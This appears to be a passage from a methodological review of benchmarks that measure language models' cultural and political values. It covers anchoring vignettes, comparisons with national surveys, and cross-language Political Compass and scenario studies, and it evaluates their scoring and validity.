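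The experiment in which Kapteyn and colleagues showed people disguised descriptions of themselves can be adapted as follows:

1. In each language, ask the model to decide about 20 concrete cases, such as whether a woman may divorce a husband who gambles. Use opposite wordings to cancel any preference for "yes" or "no".
2. Turn the decisions into a description of a stranger who accepts divorce in some of the cases and rejects it in others.
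3. In new conversations, have the model rate this stranger among several others, including some based on the choices of other models.
4. Compare the stranger's rating with the model's self-assessment in each language.

Suppose the decisions are the same in English and Korean. In English, the model rates both itself and the stranger 3. In Korean, it rates itself 3 but the stranger 4. It is then one category stricter with itself than with the stranger in Korean, so the vignette correction would place it too low in that language. If the gap were the same size in both languages, it would largely cancel out in the comparison.

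The stranger described in a vignette should be based on choices, because models' general descriptions of themselves are poor evidence of what they do. Human raters should check that the vignette's description matches those choices. On a scale related to helpfulness, Contreras found that models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with other models' ratings of their behaviour, but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples.

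The model might recognise its own views and rate them differently. The strangers based on other models' choices provide a check on this. There is also some evidence that the effect may be small. When Vera Pichardo had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o rate text that Haiku had written, their errors had nearly the same spread.

A second test is possible only with a model. In a new conversation, the researcher assigns the model Maria's view in the prompt and asks it to rate itself. Its answer should match the rating it gives Maria. The researcher then repeats this with Rosa's and Ana's views to cover the rest of the scale. A mismatch would be a clear failure, but a match is weaker evidence because playing a role may remove the caution that affects the model's ordinary answers.

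The self-assessment may also contain little information about the model. Martorell and Bianchi found that their models' ratings changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's own. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' self-descriptions fitted other models about as well as the models that gave them. A model's self-assessment can therefore be generic even if its thresholds are consistent.

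### Testing vignette equivalence on a model

Comparing the distances between the ratings of Rosa, Maria and Ana would miss a shift that moves all three ratings by the same amount. A model can read several languages in one prompt, so the researcher can look for such a shift by pairing the story in each language with the question and answer categories in each language.

Suppose the model rates Maria 3 when the whole prompt is in English and 4 when it is all in Korean. The researcher then combines the Korean story with the English question and categories. If the rating is 3, the story is probably equivalent, and the difference comes from the question or the categories. If it is 4, the Korean story conveys a more accepting view, and the vignettes need a new translation. Combining the English story with the Korean question and categories should lead to the same conclusion. Because mixed prompts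 are unusual and might themselves affect the answers, agreement between the two combinations matters more than either result alone.

The researcher can also ask the model whether Maria would accept the divorce of a woman whose husband drinks, and whether Maria's neighbours would think her bold. If the first answer differs between languages, this suggests that the translation has changed her view. A difference in the second suggests that the model imagines her in a different society, which may affect the rating even when the translation is accurate.

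Existing evidence is moderately encouraging. Huang and colleagues found that the same model's judgements of moral stories in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. Models therefore seem to order short stories in much the same way across languages. But the correlation fell to 0.43 for stories about clear wrongdoing, where nearly all judgements were severe. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant shift in judgements between languages. Finally, the models were judging acts, which is a different task from rating how accepting a person is.

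### A checklist for benchmarks

Readers can use the same requirements to judge benchmarks that have no vignettes, though which requirements apply depends on the claim being made. For example, comparing models in one language requires no translation checks, and comparing one model's answers in two languages requires no human data.

| What to check | What a sound benchmark does | What remains uncertain otherwise |
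|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Has the model rate the same fixed cases, on the same scale as its own answer, in every language or role | Whether two answers differ in opinion or in the use of categories |
| Language and country | Varies the language of the prompt and the country it names separately | Which of the two changed the answers |
| Translation | Tests at least two independent translations of the questions and answer labels, and reports the difference between them | Whether a difference between languages comes from the wording |
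| Reverse keying | Balances questions on which agreement raises the score with questions on which it lowers the score, and varies the order of the options | Whether a score reflects a value or a preference for certain answers |
| Sampling | Uses many wordings with several answers each, reports refusals, and calculates uncertainty over wordings or models instead of single answers | Whether the result would survive a different prompt |
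| Human data | Compares the model with people who answered the same question with the same options, and who rated the same anchors | Whether a category means the same for the model and for the population |

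## Judging benchmarks that compare models with national surveys

Several benchmarks give a language model questions from national surveys and score how closely its answers match those of people in each country. None of them collects ratings of anchoring vignettes from the model or the people. A poor score can therefore mean that the model's answers express different opinions from those of people in the country, or only that the model and the people use the answer categories differently.

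### How answers become a score

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions in a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Of these, 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compare the probability P that the model gives to each option with the share Q of a country's respondents who chose it. If M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

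√(½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)),

where the sums run over the options. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The benchmark's score is 1 minus this distance, averaged over the questions.

This measure ignores the order of the options, which Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) consider a serious fault in *WorldValuesBench*. If everyone in a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 is nearly right and one that always answers 10 is badly wrong, but this measure gives both the same score. They instead rescale every question to run from 0 to 1 and use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance respects the order of the options, but used this way it treats all steps between categories as equal in size.

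Other studies use the squared difference between the model's average answer and the country's, or use correlations. All these measures are calculated from the recorded categories, so unequal thresholds affect them all, though to different degrees.

### The same opinions with different thresholds

Suppose that people in two countries hold exactly the same opinions on some question, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They answer on a four-point scale. The thresholds are at −1, 0 and 1 in the first country and at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in the second, where people need a higher level before they choose each category. The answers are then:

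| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% | 2.50 |
| Second country | 31% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 2.07 |

To make the two distributions equal, 19% of the answers would have to move to another category, although no opinion differs. A model that reproduces the first country's answers perfectly would get these scores:

| Measure | Against the first country | Against the second country |
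|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon similarity (1 is a perfect match) | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Wasserstein distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Squared difference between averages, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.021 |

The model looks misaligned with the second country. If every question had a threshold shift like the one in the example, two countries with identical opinions would appear further apart than Americans and Germans did over the 143 questions that Libovický used, where their average squared difference was 0.016.

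Unequal thresholds can also hide a real difference. If opinions in the second country were half a standard deviation higher, the two countries' answers would be identical, and the model would match both perfectly.

### Which countries a model resembles

Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic model trained mostly on English text. When they asked it the survey questions without naming a country, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

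Tao and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with five GPT models and the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The English prompts told the model that it was an average human being. According to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the answers came closest to those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Naming a country in the prompt helped with the newer models, but sometimes made the match worse.

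Both studies tested models that are now out of date, but later work has tested the pattern again. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put 39 World Values Survey questions and the 24 questions of Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models from the United States, Europe and China, in 11 languages. They asked every question 12 times between November 2024 and April 2025. To compare the models with people, they used the 23 World Values Survey questions on which answers varied enough. When they asked the models to answer simply as a human, the average correlation between the models' answers and a country's was 0.75 for Germany, 0.73 for the United States, 0.71 for the Netherlands and 0.68 for Japan. It was 0.17 for Turkey, 0.14 for Egypt and 0.10 for India. The models from China showed much the same pattern as the others.

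A correlation across questions is better evidence than a distance score because it would not change if people in one country gave higher answers on every question by the same amount. The ranking could still be wrong if thresholds differ more on some subjects than on others, for example if people in one country use the scale cautiously only for questions about sex.

Adding more models does not reduce that risk, because the same error in the national survey answers would affect every comparison.

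*Measuring the Machine*, which found that models prefer some answer labels regardless of meaning, also shows that a model's answers need not resemble those of Western countries. The thesis compared Google's PaLM models from 2022 with the World Values Survey, after averaging over several wordings of each question and correcting for the preferred labels. On whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. The correction removes the effect of label preference, but it doesn't remove differences between the countries' thresholds.

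When a prompt names no country, a model may also answer as an AI rather than as a person. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life, without telling it to answer as a human, it sometimes chose 1 (very important) and sometimes 4 (not at all important), explaining that an AI needs no leisure. The average of such answers describes neither people nor the model. The researchers dropped these prompts from their comparison with human data, whereas GlobalOpinionQA used the original survey questions as its default prompts.

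### Changing the language or naming a country

Durmus and colleagues varied the language and the country separately, which is on the checklist. They had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. The model's answers in Russian were still closer to Americans' answers than to Russians'. Asking it in English how someone from Russia would respond moved its answers towards those Russians gave.

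The model's answers improved on average, but some became caricatures. About 31% of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model chose that option 0.8% of the time by default, which was about 30 points too low, and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would answer, which was about 43 points too high.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn repeated the comparison on a larger scale. For each question, they calculated how well the differences between a model's answers for 11 countries matched the differences between the people there. The average correlations were:

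| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| In the country's language, answering as a human | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| In the country's language, answering as a person from there | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| In English, answering as a person from there | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the country improved the match with national surveys more than using its language did, and naming it in English worked best. Cao and colleagues (2023) had earlier found better matches in the local language, using Hofstede's questionnaire and an older version of ChatGPT. The newer result deserves more weight because it covers ten models and two questionnaires.

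The benchmark does not show why models' answers match national surveys less closely in the local language. The models may use the scale differently in each language. Asking them to rate a few vignettes in each language could have tested this.

Differences between languages may also come from translation, even when the texts are official. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed that "having casual sex" had become "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships" in the German survey, while the Arabic text referred to sex outside marriage. A model's German answers are still comparable with German survey answers because both respond to the same text, but German answers are not comparable with English ones.

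Country prompts can also produce answers typical of a region instead of a country. When models answered in English as an Egyptian, their answers correlated at 0.48 with those of Egyptians, but at 0.67 with those of Iranians and 0.57 with those of Indians. Part of this difference may come from the choice of questions. The survey did not ask Egyptians about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex or sex before marriage, so their correlation is based on 19 questions instead of 23.

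### Distances on Hofstede's dimensions

Hofstede's questionnaire has 24 questions, each with five answer categories, and combines four of them into each of six dimensions. In the 2013 version, the score for individualism is

35 × (security − personal time) + 35 × (respected job − interesting work) + constant,

where each term is a country's average answer on how important that feature would be in an ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance).

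The formula for Hofstede's scores subtracts answers from each other, so a habit of choosing higher numbers on every question cancels out. This removes one of the errors that distort distances between raw answers, but the formula doesn't correct for a population's use of a narrow range of answers. If the two differences are 1 and 0.5, they contribute 52.5 points, but a population with the same opinions that uses only half the scale would get 26.25.

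A model that always answers 3 has differences of zero, so its score on every dimension equals the constant. This affects how to interpret the largest study of this kind, in which Sukiennik and colleagues (2025) tested ten models against 20 countries. They had each model give only its most likely answer and measured the absolute difference between its scores and each country's. According to Libovický, they found that models generally fall in the cultural middle ground and match the United States best. Moderate scores may reflect moderate values, but a model that avoids taking a position would also produce them.

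Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that the published national scores include a constant for each dimension, and that nobody has reported the values of these constants. The distance between a model and a country therefore depends on the constant that the researcher chooses for the model. Correlations across countries on a single dimension avoid this problem, because adding a constant does not change them.

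Several of the questions also suit a model poorly, such as how often it feels nervous or how it would describe its health. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn mention a study that entered a neutral 3 for these questions, which again pulls the model's scores towards the middle. They instead left out invalid answers and reported how often these occurred. The question about pride in one's citizenship had the fewest valid answers.

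### Predicting the answers of particular people

WorldValuesBench instead tests whether a model can predict a person's answer to a World Values Survey question from a description of that person. Zhao and colleagues built more than 20 million examples from 239 questions and over 93,000 respondents in 64 countries and territories. They tested models on 36 of the questions, using English prompts that gave the respondent's country, level of education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside.

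They counted the questions on which the model's answers came within a given Wasserstein distance of the human ones:

| Model | Within 0.2 | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| Alpaca 7B | 11.1% | 0% |

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the cut-off. The threshold shift in the earlier example produces a distance of 0.14, which passes at a cut-off of 0.2 and fails at 0.1. Vicuna and Alpaca did worse than a baseline that chose every answer equally often.

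These figures also pool respondents worldwide. A model that rates religion too important in Asia and not important enough in Africa could still match the pooled answers well. Zhao and colleagues report separate results for urban and rural respondents, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on the urban group at the stricter cut-off. But they define their groups by continent, so respondents from Japan and Iran can fall into the same group.

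The four models are long out of date, but the questions remain in use. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same 36 questions to check whether invented characters with assigned backgrounds give culturally plausible answers. The 36 are the first three questions in each of the survey's 12 categories. Choosing them this way makes the set easy to reproduce, but it doesn't select for questions that work equally well across countries.

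### Ten recent models and 50,116 Europeans

The most up-to-date of these comparisons is the one by Wightman and colleagues, who used the European Social Survey of 2023–24. They asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 47 questions in English, without naming a country. They took each model's most frequent answer from 20 attempts and compared it with the answers of all 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. The score for one person and one question is

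1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of categories,

which again treats all steps on the scale as equal.

Average scores were highest in Scandinavia and central Europe and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09. Both within and between countries, models' answers were closer to those of richer and more educated people. The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted every country to the same mix of age, education, income, religion and other characteristics, so differences in the make-up of the populations did not explain them.

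The model's answers are the same whichever country they are compared with, so differences between countries' scores come entirely from the human answers, including any differences in how people use the scale. In the earlier example, a model that answers 3 would score 0.80 on average in the first country and 0.73 in the second, a gap of 0.06 even though the two populations have the same opinions. If it answered 2, it would score 0.03 higher in the second country. Over many questions such errors partly offset each other, but they may not cancel completely.

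Wightman and colleagues did test whether their findings came from some groups choosing the ends of the scale more often than others. They calculated how each group would score against an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint, and the resulting pattern did not explain their main findings. This check measures how far people's answers spread from the middle, so it can't detect that people in one country need a stronger opinion before they say "agree".

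The midpoint matters more for ranking the models. If respondents were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76, and one that always answered 5 would score 0.60. The actual models scored between 0.58 and 0.75 on the questions that all of them answered. The top three were Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745), Mistral Large (0.708) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.703), the same three that Wightman and colleagues describe as favouring middle answers. A high score may therefore reflect caution more than agreement. The researchers put little weight on the absolute scores, which changed noticeably when they resampled the models' answers, while the differences between groups of people stayed stable.

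The evidence of metric invariance for Schwartz's 21 value questions, cited to defend comparing countries, does not justify comparing average scores. A partial remedy is to subtract each respondent's average over all 21 answers before comparing people, as Schwartz advises. This removes a general tendency to say "like me", but the alignment score uses the raw answers without this correction.

### How prompting and decoding change the verdict

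Libovický's February 2026 study shows how much a result can depend on choices that researchers often treat as technical details. Each of the four small models gave either just a number or its reasoning followed by a number, and either produced the most likely text or sampled many times from its probabilities.

For the Mistral model in English, the average squared differences were:

| | United States | Britain | Germany | Iran | China |
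|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only, most likely text | 0.094 | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| Number only, sampled | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.056 |
| Reasoning first, most likely text | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
| Reasoning first, sampled | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

In three of the four settings, the model is closest to the United States or Britain. In the other, it is closest to China, followed by Iran. EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, was closest to Iran when it gave only a number in English and Libovický sampled the answers (0.045, against 0.059 for the United States). A researcher who tested only that setting could have reported that a European model's values were closest to Iran's.

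The number of samples and the choice of measure also matter. The squared difference needed about 100 samples to settle, and a measure based on the whole distribution needed several hundred. Most of the earlier studies that Libovický lists used one to ten samples. The two measures largely agreed on which settings and countries gave a good match for Mistral (a correlation of 0.83), but hardly agreed for Llama 3 (0.28).

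Even in the setting where Mistral's average answers most closely matched the Americans', the correlations between its answers differed from those of every population in the study. They were 1.62 away from the Americans' correlations, and the distances for all six populations ranged from 1.56 to 1.78, while no two populations were more than 0.95 apart.

Much of this distance comes from the strength of the correlations. Mistral's opinions were more strongly correlated with each other than Americans' were, with an overall strength of 2.80 against 1.66 on the same measure. That difference alone implies a distance of at least 1.14. Llama 3's correlations were almost exactly as strong as the Americans' (1.70), but it was still 1.29 away, so its correlations must link different opinions. A model whose answers were entirely unrelated to each other would be 1.66 from the Americans, hardly further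 than Mistral.

All four models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may answer more consistently. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the answers of their ten commercial models, the most frequent answer never changed for 75% of model-question pairs. But they used only one wording and one setting for each question, so their result does not show that leading models would pass Libovický's test.

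### Predicting answers and measuring values

One defence of these benchmarks is that they only need to test how well a model predicts people's answers. Suppose a polling company wants to know how many people in Turkey will call religion "very important". A good prediction has to reflect Turkish respondents' thresholds for "very important" as well as their opinions, so the raw answers are the right target, and correcting them with vignettes would make the prediction worse.

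This defence is sound for WorldValuesBench, as Zhao and colleagues define its task, and for prompts that ask how someone from a named country would respond. It does not cover the answers a model gives when it isn't assigned a role, because those are not predictions of anyone's answers. A researcher can still report that such answers are closer to the American answers than to the Egyptian ones, but thresholds may explain part of the difference.

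The defence also fails when researchers describe the result in terms of values. Zhao and colleagues interpret a smaller distance as better "value awareness". But a model that had learned exactly how devout people in Turkey are would score badly if it hadn't also learned how they use a four-point scale. Memorising the published percentages would produce a good score even if the model had learned nothing about what people believe. Wightman and colleagues consider such memorisation likely for the World Values Survey because its questions and results have long been public, which is one reason they chose a different survey.

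Durmus and colleagues were more careful, warning that the surveys were not designed for language models and have limited validity when used on them.

### Whether the surveys contain vignettes

Researchers could easily add anchors if the surveys had already asked people to rate vignettes about values. But there are no such vignettes among the European Social Survey questions that Wightman and colleagues list or the World Values Survey questions that these studies describe. Hofstede's questionnaire has none either, since all 24 of its questions are used to calculate the six dimensions.

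Schwartz's 21 questions in the European Social Survey are similar in form to anchoring vignettes. Each describes an invented person, for example someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and asks how much that person is like the respondent. But respondents make a single comparison instead of rating the person and themselves separately on the same scale, so researchers can't tell from the answers whether people in one country say "very much like me" more readily than people in others.

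The same survey also contains a small experiment on answer scales. It gave random groups of respondents versions of three climate change questions with answers from 0 to 10, 1 to 5 or 0 to 4. Researchers could use this to check whether the gap between two countries depends on the scale. A gap that stayed the same would be reassuring but not conclusive, because people might be equally strict on each scale.

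Researchers could find out whether thresholds differ enough to change a benchmark's ranking without repeating a whole survey. They would need new samples of people in two or three countries to rate a few vignettes for a handful of questions.

### Verdicts

All the benchmarks lack anchors, so the table lists their other strengths and weaknesses on the checklist.

| Benchmark | Strength | Weakness | Verdict |
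|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Varies language and country separately | One model from 2023 and one translation per language | Good evidence that this model's answers resembled Western ones; no evidence about the cause |
| Cultural map of Tao and colleagues | Compares models with many countries on an established map | Ten questions, English only | Later studies support the broad pattern; exact positions on the map are unreliable |
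| WorldValuesBench | States a clear prediction task | Pools countries; results only for old models | Valid as a test of predicting recorded answers, not as a measure of values |
| Distances on Hofstede's dimensions | Formula cancels a general shift towards high or low numbers | Unknown constants; middling answers look like moderate values | Weak evidence about which country a model resembles |
| Bulté and Rigouts Terryn | Ten models, 11 languages, repeated answers, reported refusals | One wording per question in each language | Good evidence that naming a country works better than using its language |
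| Wightman and colleagues | Recent models, individual respondents, a check for extreme answers | English only; scores favour middling models | Useful for showing whose recorded answers are closest; weak for ranking models or explaining gaps between countries |
| Libovický | Compares prompts, decoding and measures on the same questions | Small models | Strong evidence that a single setting is not enough |

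## Judging scenario tests and political questionnaires

Some tests of language models' values don't compare the models' answers with a national survey. Political questionnaires turn a model's answers into a political position, such as libertarian left, and scenario tests count how often the model picks one of two opposing courses of action. Countries' thresholds don't affect these results, because no population takes part. But the way models use the answer options can still affect them if it differs between languages or models.

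### How the Political Compass scores answers

The Political Compass is a questionnaire of 62 statements, each with four response options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no middle category. The weights of the chosen options add up to a position on an economic axis from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social axis from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

The website doesn't publish its weights, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed them in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers and recording the resulting positions. Eighteen statements count towards the economic position, 43 towards the social one, and one towards neither. Moving an answer from one end of the scale to the other changes the economic position by 1.11 points on average, and the social position by 0.47.

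A model's position therefore depends on how strongly it answers as well as on which side it takes. If it takes the same side on every statement in English and French but says "strongly" more often in French, its score will be further from the centre in French. A difference in thresholds would then look like a difference in politics.

The strength of a model's answers can change separately from the political side they favor. When Debevc and colleagues told Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly" answers to economic statements fell from 61% to 21%. The share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

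The Compass is only partly balanced against a habit of agreeing. Agreeing moves the economic score left on nine statements and right on nine, so the habit largely cancels out. The social statements split 12 to 31, so the habit skews the social score. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis but +4.36 on the social one, and look clearly authoritarian.

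Anchoring vignettes would work here because the options form a graded scale. For a statement about taxing the rich, researchers could also have the model rate how strongly two invented people would agree, one who wants to raise the top rate by one percentage point and one who wants to raise it by thirty. An easier check is to score each answer only as agreement or disagreement and see whether the difference between languages remains.

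### Five models in English, Spanish and French

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave five models the official versions of the Compass. They presented each statement in a new conversation and ran the whole questionnaire four times in each language. The table gives the average economic position, then the average social position.

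| | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65, −3.87 | −3.53, −3.23 | −0.87, +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68, −5.28 | −5.75, −6.74 | −6.62, −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71, −6.09 | −5.81, −6.67 | −7.43, −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28, −6.03 | −6.28, −6.44 | −5.96, −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87, −5.35 | −6.59, −6.55 | −6.18, −7.39 |

All five models score on the economic left in every language, and all score on the libertarian side except GPT-3.5 in French. Their exact positions are much less stable across languages. GPT-5.2 scores 1.72 points further left in French than in English, equivalent to changing its answers to about one and a half of the 18 economic statements from one end of the scale to the other.

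To test whether a few statements caused such shifts, Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of statements from the questionnaire and recalculated each difference. They compared three pairs of languages for five models on two axes, giving 30 differences. Thirteen were robust, meaning that at least 90% of the recalculated values lay in a range that excluded zero. Five of the 13 were for GPT-3.5 and none were for Qwen-2.5.

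The shifts were large enough to change which of two models looked further left or more libertarian. Of the ten pairs among the five models, four changed order on the economic axis between English and Spanish, and four between English and French. On the social axis, four pairs changed order in Spanish and five in French. Shuffling the models at random would reverse five pairs on average.

Some of these reversals mean little, since GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English. The four economic reversals in Spanish are harder to dismiss. They all occurred because Mistral Large was the furthest right of the five models on the economic axis in English but the furthest left in Spanish.

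In French, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large were all further from the centre on both axes than in English. Their opinions may be more left-wing and libertarian in French, or they may choose the "strongly" options more readily. The positions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the individual answers could be.

### A second translation, new wordings and another test

An official translation can change a statement's meaning. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found ten such statements in the Spanish version, and leaving them out did not change the direction of any robust shift between Spanish and English. They also used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. The new Spanish text differed from the official one in 55 of the 62 statements, yet 12 of the 13 robust shifts remained. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in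 Spanish, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19.

Rewording the statements within each language, by translating them into German and back, changed the results more. Most of the French results held, and GPT-5.2's economic shift grew from −1.72 to −3.06. But GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared, going from +2.13 to −0.03. Four of the five models were now clearly further left economically in Spanish than in English, whereas only Mistral Large had been before.

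The English text seems to be the main reason. Rewording it moved four of the models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so the wording may not explain the whole shift. Even so, rewording the English changed the models' positions about as much as most changes of language did.

The pattern changed again on the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large were all further left economically in Spanish than in English, whereas only Mistral Large had shown a robust shift of this kind on the Compass. GPT-3.5's earlier shift to the right did not appear on the IDRlabs test.

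The study is strong evidence that positions measured in different languages are not interchangeable, but much weaker evidence for any particular claim, such as that GPT-5.2 is more left-wing in French. That shift persisted with a new translation and a new wording, but without anchors it could still come from how the model uses "strongly".

### Why other studies find more or fewer differences

Most other studies using the Compass also find that language matters. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025 in 14 languages, presenting each statement with 11 different prompts. Of the 91 possible language pairs, 53 differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis for Aya-Expanse 32B, compared with 16 and 13 for Qwen3 8B. The number of refusals and other unusable answers varied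 too, and Aya-Expanse 32B gave about 35 times as many in Persian as in English. Positions calculated from answers to different sets of statements are not fully comparable.

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) covered 15 models and 33 languages in *Navigating the Political Compass*. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the language spread a model's positions about two and a half times as widely as assigning it different nationalities. But the quality of the translations is unclear because accounts of how they were made differ. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe them as machine translations, while Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), who reused them in *Bias Beyond Borders*, say that people translated and culturally adapted every statement. If machines translated the statements, translation errors could explain part of the spread.

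Nadeem and colleagues' scoring adds a further difficulty. They let models answer in sentences, and a classifier (a program that assigns texts to categories) then chose one of the four options. They multiplied the classifier's confidence by 10 for "strongly" answers and by 5 for the others, so a "strongly agree" would score 9 at 90% confidence but 6 at 60%. If the classifier's confidence is lower in Urdu than in English, the same opinion will look more moderate in Urdu.

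Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave models 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from European voting-advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. They found no significant difference in overall left-right position between English and any other language. Answers did differ on a few single issues. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did.

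This study and that of Levy Yeyati and colleagues both included English, Spanish and French and tested a version of GPT-3.5, so neither the choice of languages nor the choice of models can be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 moved 4.8 points to the right in French on the Compass, but its answers to the voting-advice statements differed significantly between languages only on particular issues.

The number of answer options is a more likely cause. A model that said "strongly" more often in one language than in another would get different scores in the two languages on the Compass, but the same score from Weeber and colleagues, who reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement.

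The studies also asked different statistical questions:

| | Answer options | What the significance test treats as observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Four | Apparently the 11 prompts around the same statements | Many pairs of languages differ |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Four | The statements, matched between languages | 13 of 30 differences are robust |
| Weeber and colleagues | Two | The statements, not matched between languages | Almost no differences |

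Suppose a model's average answer to 40 statements is 0.10 higher in one language than in another. If its answers to different statements have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference, without matching statements across languages, is 0.8 × √(2/40) = 0.18, and the difference is far from significant. If the model's average over the same 40 statements has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across 11 prompts, the standard error is 0.05 × √(2/11) = 0.02, and the same difference is highly significant. The test across prompts checks whether the difference would hold with another prompt around these statements. A claim about political opinions requires the difference to hold with other statements, which the test across statements checks, though a non-significant result in that test doesn't show that the difference is zero.

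Weeber and colleagues also selected their models, keeping the six of 15 whose answers passed at least half of their tests of robustness to wording. This is a sensible way to exclude noise, but the models sensitive to wording may also be the ones sensitive to language.

Their other experiment is better evidence that a model's opinions carry over between languages. They used only English party manifestos to train two small models to take left-wing or right-wing positions, and the models' answers moved by similar amounts in all five languages. Debevc and colleagues support a middle view. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages while varying the instructions, answer symbols and order of the options. Changing the language often shifted positions by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but models playing different political roles usually kept their places relative to each other. The findings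 therefore conflict less than they seem to. Models probably take similar sides in these languages, but the strength of their answers and their reactions to particular wordings vary from one language to another.

### Scenarios with two acceptable options

Other researchers avoid agreement scales by using forced-choice scenarios. Wang and colleagues introduced this format for cultural values in 2024 with the CDEval benchmark. Each item describes a situation and two acceptable actions that represent opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. There is no correct answer, and the score is the share of choices that favor one of the two values.

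Didenko and colleagues, who built on CDEval, point out that it fits the weights of its prompt templates separately for each model, so two models' scores can rest on different mixtures of prompts. Forcing a model to choose between options can also create a preference. When CDEval's developers checked six answers that GPT-4 gave in its own words, five were balanced between the options.

Didenko and colleagues' own benchmark, GYROval, appeared in September 2026. It has 224 scenarios, one for each combination of seven themes (such as family and work), eight aspects of values and four roles: the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges another person's behaviour. Half the scenarios measure sacred versus secular values, and the other half measure obedient versus emancipative values. Both scales are based on the Inglehart-Welzel axes. Twenty models, including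 GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in English, and 11 of them also answered in Russian. Two of the 20, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers, so they effectively count as one model.

The researchers ranked the models under each condition and measured how well the rankings agreed. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

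| What changed | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Theme | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |

All of these correlations are better than chance, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the rankings are stable. That conclusion is convincing for temperature and fairly convincing for language, but only partly true for themes and roles. Each theme has just 16 scenarios per axis, so perfectly stable models would reach a correlation of only about 0.44 on the sacred–secular axis, close to the observed value. For roles, the observed correlation is 0.35, well below the 0.56 that perfectly stable models would reach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but the small Russian model T-lite ranged from 19th to fourth on the emancipative axis.

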